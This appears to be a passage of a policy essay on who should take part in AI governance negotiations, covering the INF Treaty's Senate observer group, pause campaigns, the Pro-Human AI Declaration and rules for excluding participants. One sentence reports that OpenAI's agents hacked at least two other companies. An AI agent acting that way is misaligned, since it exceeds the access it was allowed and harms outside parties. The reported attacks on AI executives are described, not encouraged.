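In 1985, when Ronald Reagan's negotiators were about to open new talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva, the Senate had still not approved three nuclear agreements that presidents had signed with the Soviets in the 1970s. The Senate's leaders, the Republican Robert Dole and the Democrat Robert Byrd, responded by forming the Arms Control Observer Group. About a dozen senators from both parties travelled to Geneva, where they received confidential briefings and met Soviet delegates but did not negotiate. They could tell the American negotiators early on which terms would cause trouble in the Senate, and could later explain the result to their colleagues.

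Including Democrats became more important when they won control of the Senate in November 1986, in the middle of the talks. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

The group probably helped, but the treaty had other advantages. Most Democrats already favoured arms control, and Reagan's anti-communist record could reassure many conservatives, though four of the five votes against the treaty came from his own party. The treaty was also easy to defend because the Soviet Union had to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. Because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote, Reagan would have had to consult Democrats even without the group.

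The Senate still asserted itself despite the observers' presence. Byrd held up the debate in the spring of 1988 until the two governments had settled disagreements over inspections. This delay was a benefit of including the opposition, because it removed ambiguities before the treaty took effect. It was also short compared with the years-long delays to the earlier agreements.

The United States stayed in the INF Treaty much longer than it stayed in the Iran deal. Four presidents after Reagan, two from each party, kept the treaty. Trump withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian missile that the Obama administration had also judged to be a violation. The Senate had approved the treaty overwhelmingly in 1988, but this could not stop him, since presidents have in practice left treaties without asking the Senate. Cross-party support makes withdrawal less attractive, because fewer politicians have promised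 to withdraw and more would have to explain changing their minds. But it cannot make an agreement worth keeping when the other side appears to be cheating.

An observer group would suit international talks on AI better than a seat for the opposition at the negotiating table. The government would still present a single position abroad, and its opponents would learn what it was conceding before they had to vote. An observer group would be less useful for a purely voluntary accord like the one Trump signed, because the opposition has nothing to ratify. The administration could still invite members of both parties to follow how the companies write their standards.

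### Reasons to keep the opposition out

An opposition party may gain more from refusing a good agreement than from joining it. In February 2024, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, the Republican senator James Lankford negotiated a border security bill that gave his party much of what it had asked for. Trump, who was campaigning on immigration, urged Republicans to reject it, and the Senate blocked the bill within days of its release. Lankford had taken part in every stage of the negotiations but could not win his party's support for the bill.

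Democrats could do the same with AI in 2028. If voters trust them more on guardrails, they would give up a campaign issue by passing a joint law with Trump. But they have less reason to hold out because they control Congress, and voters may blame them too if nothing passes. The 2019 trade vote also showed that a party can want an achievement even when it shares the credit. A government can test the opposition's intentions by asking which terms would win a certain number of votes. If the answer changes each time the government accepts it, the opposition is probably stalling.

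Confidentiality is a more manageable problem. An opposition member who dislikes a draft has a motive to leak it, and papers on frontier AI might describe how to get past a model's safeguards. But members of a president's own administration also leak. American law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress, drawn equally from the two parties. Something similar would work for dangerous test results. It would be a poor way to handle the rest of an AI agreement, because eight members who could not discuss the agreement could not persuade several hundred colleagues to vote for it.

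The more serious worry is that agreement between the parties can protect a bad policy from scrutiny. In August 1964 Congress authorised military action in Vietnam by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, relying partly on reports of an attack on American ships that almost certainly never took place. An opposition that has endorsed a policy is slow to investigate it, because the findings would embarrass its own leaders.

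The original FRONTIER Act carried a smaller version of this risk. Members of both parties wrote it together and proposed to stop states from adding duties for developers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* that a provision overriding state laws drew more opposition than anything else in the earlier joint draft. If both parties in Congress had accepted it, the politicians best placed to notice a weak federal rule might have been state legislators who no longer had the power to improve on it. The opposition can lower this risk by agreeing to an independent review after two or three years and keeping the right to publish a minority report. Someone also has to stay outside the agreement and have enough information to criticise it.

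### Countries without a legal opposition

In China, no party may lawfully compete with the Communist Party for power. The eight smaller legal parties accept its leadership. A foreign government that negotiates with China on AI therefore need not fear that a Chinese election will undo an agreement. Chinese negotiators have more reason to worry that the next American president might undo one.

China's commitments are not necessarily more durable. A leader who faces no organised opposition can reverse a policy quickly, and a successor may do so for reasons outsiders cannot foresee. Officials, generals and state-backed companies can also obstruct an agreement, and they may have enough influence to make their consent necessary in practice, which is the informal kind of ratification that Putnam described. Foreign negotiators have few ways to consult these groups separately, and inviting exiled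 dissidents would probably end the talks.

Without an opposition, there are also fewer people who might expose cheating on a treaty. In a democracy, a rival party, a newspaper or a court can reveal that the government has let a developer skip its tests. Where the authorities can silence all of these, the other country has to rely more on inspection. The INF Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, so it did not depend on Soviet citizens being free to criticise their government. Models are easier to hide than missiles, so an AI treaty with a one-party state would need checks that nobody has yet shown to work on the same scale.

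## Safety critics and movements that want AI development stopped

People who want frontier AI to develop more slowly now include some who build it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 about how to slow the technology down. Members of the group Stop AI have sat in front of OpenAI's doors to keep its staff out. Unlike an opposition party, critics like these have no votes in the legislature to offer a negotiator, so they can offer only expertise, public support or an end to their protests. Their demands in return would depend on how far they accept that companies should build such systems at all.

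### What each kind of critic could sign

Some of the critics are employees of the AI companies, a group of whom published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development everywhere at once. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

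Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff would defy their managers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, in which the signatories made up about 10 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind.

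These employees could sign an agreement under which all the leading developers slow down together and inspectors check that they do. Each company would give up the chance to pull ahead of its rivals and would have to show inspectors some of how it trains its models. Employees who own shares might lose money. The signatories would probably also disagree about when to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping. By September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a signatory, thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

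Many campaign groups want legal limits now. They could support a law with compulsory audits, incident reports and penalties, but they would have to accept that a company that passes its audit may then build something more capable. In the United States they might also have to accept one federal rule in place of stricter state laws, which many refuse to do. Encode, a campaign group, describes a petition with more than 3,800 signatures that urged Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. Trahan did cosponsor the FRONTIER Act, though her later outline dropped its limits on state laws. Other groups threaten politicians with defeat. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action promised "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety regulation.

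Other critics want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 call for a pause, published a statement demanding this in October 2025, and AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that companies can develop superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it. Even this ban could therefore end, provided that somebody can decide when scientists agree and what counts as strong public support.

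These critics could support a treaty that limits the computing power a developer may use to train a model and lets inspectors track the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone, published a draft of such a treaty in 2025. Supporters of a ban would have to tolerate existing models and close monitoring of computing equipment. Those who want a permanent ban would have to drop that demand or leave the question of permanence for later.

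Inspectors need to be able to detect secret training runs whether a treaty slows AI development or bans it. MIRI and OpenAI's staff could therefore support the same research into inspection while disagreeing about its purpose. But MIRI's Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, and others at more than 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it. Critics who share his view also risk helping a government develop inspection tools that it never uses.

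Opponents of data centres may have no view on AI safety or on whether AI development should stop, but they can obstruct companies more than most AI campaigners can, because companies need land, water and permits. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, with delayed projects making up most of that sum. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water. The developer continued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water, a partial win for residents worried about water but not for those who wanted no data centre.

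*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, finds that communities often report being consulted but rarely feel heard. It recommends community benefit agreements, enforceable contracts in which a developer promises benefits such as local jobs, environmental protection or infrastructure spending. In return, residents usually have to stop opposing the project's permits. IHRB warns that the results depend heavily on a community's bargaining power, so a poor district may get little in exchange for dropping its opposition.

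Local protests also attract people with other aims. At a New York meeting of Humans First, a group that campaigns for human control of AI, engineers from AI companies sat with residents worried about their electricity bills, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A safety critic may join a protest against a data centre because limiting computing power slows AI development. A contract that lowers residents' bills doesn't address that aim, so the critic may protest again at the next site.

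### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI has tried to get many of these groups to support one text. From 26 to 28 January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the organisers' page for the event, lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, MIRI and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

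*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March 2026, contains 33 principles. Some are familiar from ordinary bills, such as an off-switch for powerful systems and labels on AI-generated content. Others would change the industry, including a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions as the 2025 statement, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The declaration also rejects systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. Taken literally, that would rule out the fully automated AI research that some leading companies are working towards.

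The signatories are rarely allies. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. FLI at first told journalists that the AFL-CIO had signed too, but the signatory was its Tech Institute, a separate body. The institute supported the "spirit" of the principles and insisted, in its own attached statement, that workers must help decide when and how companies introduce AI.

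According to Nguyen, 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved even the least popular principle. The organisers had chosen the guests, which made agreement more likely, and the text leaves out much that could have divided them. It calls for independent oversight but names no regulator, and for the benefits of AI to be "shared broadly" but mentions no tax. The signatories commit only to the spirit of the principles. That suited the purpose described by Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, who told Nguyen that lawmakers could resist her union alone but would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives.

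The participants' influence over the wording is harder to judge. FLI held several drafting workshops before the New Orleans meeting, and Weingarten helped with the draft although she missed the meeting. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account as a participant, describes broad discussions of wealth, dignity and privacy, with the declaration introduced at the end. Some guests therefore probably influenced the text, while others mainly approved it.

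FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen this was "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen corporate interests come to dominate earlier events because of their size and money. FLI had once worked closely with the companies. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the 23 principles from its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran large corporations that were racing each other and put shareholders before safety.

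Critics who object that companies drafted the White House Accord without them also left companies out when drafting their own declaration. But the declaration is a list of demands that binds nobody, while the accord set out how companies would supervise a technology that affects everyone else. People who share a cause are entitled to meet alone and decide what to ask for, as companies do in their trade associations. If Congress took up the declaration's proposal for criminal penalties, it would have to hear from the executives who could go to prison.

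Javorsky's reason for excluding companies also applies, on a smaller scale, to her own organisation, FLI. It chose the guests, wrote the preamble and was about to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign. A parents' group with a few volunteers may have found it hard to contradict such a host.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also paid for the poll that it offers as evidence of public support, *New Poll* (2026). In it, 80 per cent of 1,004 likely voters preferred a description of AI that serves people under strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred one of fast development with few rules. Respondents could not choose fast development with strong oversight, which many might have liked. On a separate question, 69 per cent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. But no question covered what they would give up for a ban, such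 as new medicines or a lead over China.

The declaration's website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, among the signatories. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he leads a team that aims to build a safer kind of superintelligence. If the listing is correct, he has endorsed a text that calls for a ban on such work until scientists and the public agree to it. He may believe that his project meets the spirit of the principles. His signature suggests that endorsing a broad statement can commit a signatory to little, and that people left out of the drafting may still support the result.

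### Joining or staying outside

A small campaign often has little to bargain with except its name. If PauseAI attended government talks, officials could tell journalists that even the industry's fiercest opponents had taken part, and once photographs had appeared, PauseAI could not easily correct the impression that it supported the outcome. It might also lose members who had joined because it refused to compromise. A campaign can reduce this risk of co-optation by getting the organisers to agree beforehand to call it a participant, not a supporter, and to publish its dissent with the result. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute did something similar when it used a separate statement to qualify its signature.

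Organisers worry that critics will join in order to obstruct, by raising the same objection at every meeting, leaking a draft, or walking out the night before the signing. Some officials expect the worst of such groups. Half an hour into the Humans First meeting in New York, David Sacks, who had a leading role in writing the White House's AI policy, called the group "a censorship power play" on social media. But organisers have some control over how much damage an obstructive member can do. If they let the chair settle the text after a fixed date, nobody can block it by prolonging the discussion. A walkout hurts organisers most if they have presented the critic's attendance as approval.

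Critics can also build a process of their own. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons pressed for a treaty banning the weapons, and 122 states voted to adopt one in 2017. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the negotiations and none has joined since, so no warheads have been dismantled under it. The campaign did keep its demand intact and gain a forum in which to press it. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign, was at the New Orleans meeting. A ban on superintelligence that covered only countries without frontier developers would likewise not bind the developers it was meant to stop, although it could still make building such a system less respectable.

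### Whether taking part moderates radicals

Officials sometimes hope that a place in the talks will soften a hostile movement. Political scientists call this idea the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, and it comes mostly from the study of political parties. A party that enters elections needs voters outside its base, so it drops the demands that frighten them. It has to bargain with other parties to get anything passed. It gains seats, staff and a reputation that it would lose by returning to violence or boycotts. Its leaders also spend time with opponents and may come to see some of them as reasonable.

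In her 2011 review *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, the political scientist Jillian Schwedler found that scholars used "moderation" for three different changes: a group behaves differently, the group changes its ideology, or individual members change their beliefs. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others, since a party may obey the electoral rules while its aims stay the same. Taking part in elections may also be a result of moderation rather than its cause, because a group that agrees to stand has often already decided to moderate its behaviour.

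Schwedler's earlier research compared two Islamist parties that took part in legal politics during the 1990s. Jordan's Islamic Action Front became more willing to work with secular and leftist parties, but Yemen's Islah party did not change in the same way. The Jordanian party had a more cohesive organisation, and its members debated whether their principles allowed each new form of cooperation. Islah was a looser alliance with close ties to the country's rulers. Other scholars have argued that Tunisia's Ennahda party moderated during decades of repression and exile, when it had almost no part in politics at home. Participation therefore seems neither sufficient nor always necessary to moderate a group.

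FLI helped bring critics and AI executives together in 2017, but by 2026 it preferred to meet without the executives. Getting to know them had not softened its position, though the companies had also changed in those nine years. Much of the shift in positions in 2026 came from inside the industry. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had hacked at least two other companies, Altman said developers might have to slow down.

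An official should also be cautious about hoping to moderate AI campaigns. Most already behave peacefully, so moderating them would mean persuading them to ask for less. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but also worse if the campaigns are right about the danger.

### How a radical wing affects the moderates

A movement's moderates may worry that people who break windows will discredit everyone, but they may also benefit by looking reasonable beside the radicals. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested both possibilities in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in all.

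Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same but varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, and whether it had a radical agenda. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics. A radical agenda did not have this effect. The data suggested that the moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more and were more willing to support them.

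Feinberg, Willer and another co-author had earlier found in six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. The two results are compatible, because a radical group can lose support while increasing support for a more moderate one. A study outside the laboratory also found the second effect. When the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of the group also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental organisation.

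These findings may not carry over to AI. Reading a paragraph about vandalism is different from learning that someone has tried to burn down a house, and real attacks lead to police investigations as well as changes in opinion. Higher support for a moderate group also may not lead to a stricter law. If radical action does raise support for moderates, a blockade by Stop AI could help a group that asks only for audits, whether or not that group wants the help. That benefit would not give officials evidence that the two groups are working together.

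### Attacks in 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It caused a small fire at a gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors said he carried a document about the danger of AI to humanity. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server but had held no role in the organisation. Earlier the same week, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

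In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. It expelled him and told the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices as a precaution. Stop AI wants frontier AI development to end permanently and has broken the law in protest, but it acted to protect company employees when it thought they were in danger.

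### Three hard cases

A movement that rejects any agreement permitting frontier development can still support rules that do not authorise it, such as protection for employees who report a danger. It could also help decide what evidence should make governments halt development, since such a clause would bring it closer to its aim. If it refuses those offers as well, organisers should go ahead without its signature, as they would have to with what Stedman called a total spoiler. The possibility of such a refusal is a reason to deny the movement a veto, but does not justify refusing to hear it.

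A group may also decline to keep information confidential, because it promises its members openness or thinks that the public should see everything. Such a group has broken no promise and can still comment on public drafts and testify at open hearings, but it cannot read test results that might help someone make a weapon. Organisers should show such material to very few people, whatever their opinions. If each reader has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with 10 readers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 55 per cent with 40.

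Organisers can remove a group from closed sessions if it accepts confidentiality and then leaks. The rules should make an exception for anyone who gives a regulator evidence of a serious danger. Otherwise a company could classify its own failures as confidential and have the person who reported them removed.

Violence by members is the most difficult case, because organisations differ in how much control they have over their associates. Anyone can join a public chat server, so a suspect's presence on one is poor evidence about the campaign that runs it. Organisers should look at what the group's leaders did before and after an attack. The group should lose its place if they planned, paid for or encouraged the attack, but keep it if they expelled the attacker and helped the police. A rule that removed a peaceful campaign whenever a sympathiser turned violent would let any one person, including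 someone who wanted to discredit the campaign, end its participation.

### Exclusion for conduct

These cases suggest that organisers may exclude a group if its leaders use, threaten or encourage violence or sabotage, or if it breaks a rule of the talks that every participant has accepted, but not for wanting frontier AI development to stop. Someone independent of the companies and the campaigns should decide each case on the evidence, and an excluded group should be able to return when the conduct ends, as Sinn Féin did after its suspension in 1998.

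The obvious alternative is to require everyone to accept that development will continue. The two rules lead to different results in most of the cases below.

| Participant | Rule based on conduct | Rule based on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A peaceful campaign for a permanent ban | Admit | Exclude |
| An OpenAI researcher who thinks the world may urgently need an indefinite ban | Admit | Probably exclude |
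| A developer that leaks a rival's confidential test results | Exclude from closed sessions | Admit |
| A group that wants only stricter audits but threatens engineers | Exclude | Admit |
| A campaign for a ban that expels a violent member and warns the police | Admit | Exclude |

The second row describes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". A test of opinion could therefore exclude researchers who build frontier models while admitting people who threaten those researchers.

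A working group on how to audit a model will get little done if one member keeps asking whether the model should exist. This is a practical argument for excluding people based on their opinions. But the chair can deal with the problem by keeping every speaker to the agenda, as long as the larger question gets a proper hearing somewhere else. If it never does, keeping speakers to the agenda also excludes people's opinions.

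Tests of opinion are also hard to limit once people start applying them. In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Seven years later, Heritage staff discussed AI with the American Civil Liberties Union at a meeting in New Orleans.

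A conduct rule is also hard to apply in some cases. Silence after an attack should not disqualify a group, since nobody can condemn every crime, but a group that praises an attack cannot sincerely promise to oppose violence. Peaceful lawbreaking is harder to judge. If participants had to use only lawful means, as the Mitchell Principles might suggest, Stop AI would have to end its blockades before it could join. Organisers could reasonably ask it to suspend blockades against other participants during the talks, because people negotiate badly with a group that is blocking their entrance. They have much less reason to hold past arrests for peaceful protest against it. The same standard should apply to companies, which would have to stop harassing critics with baseless lawsuits before joining.
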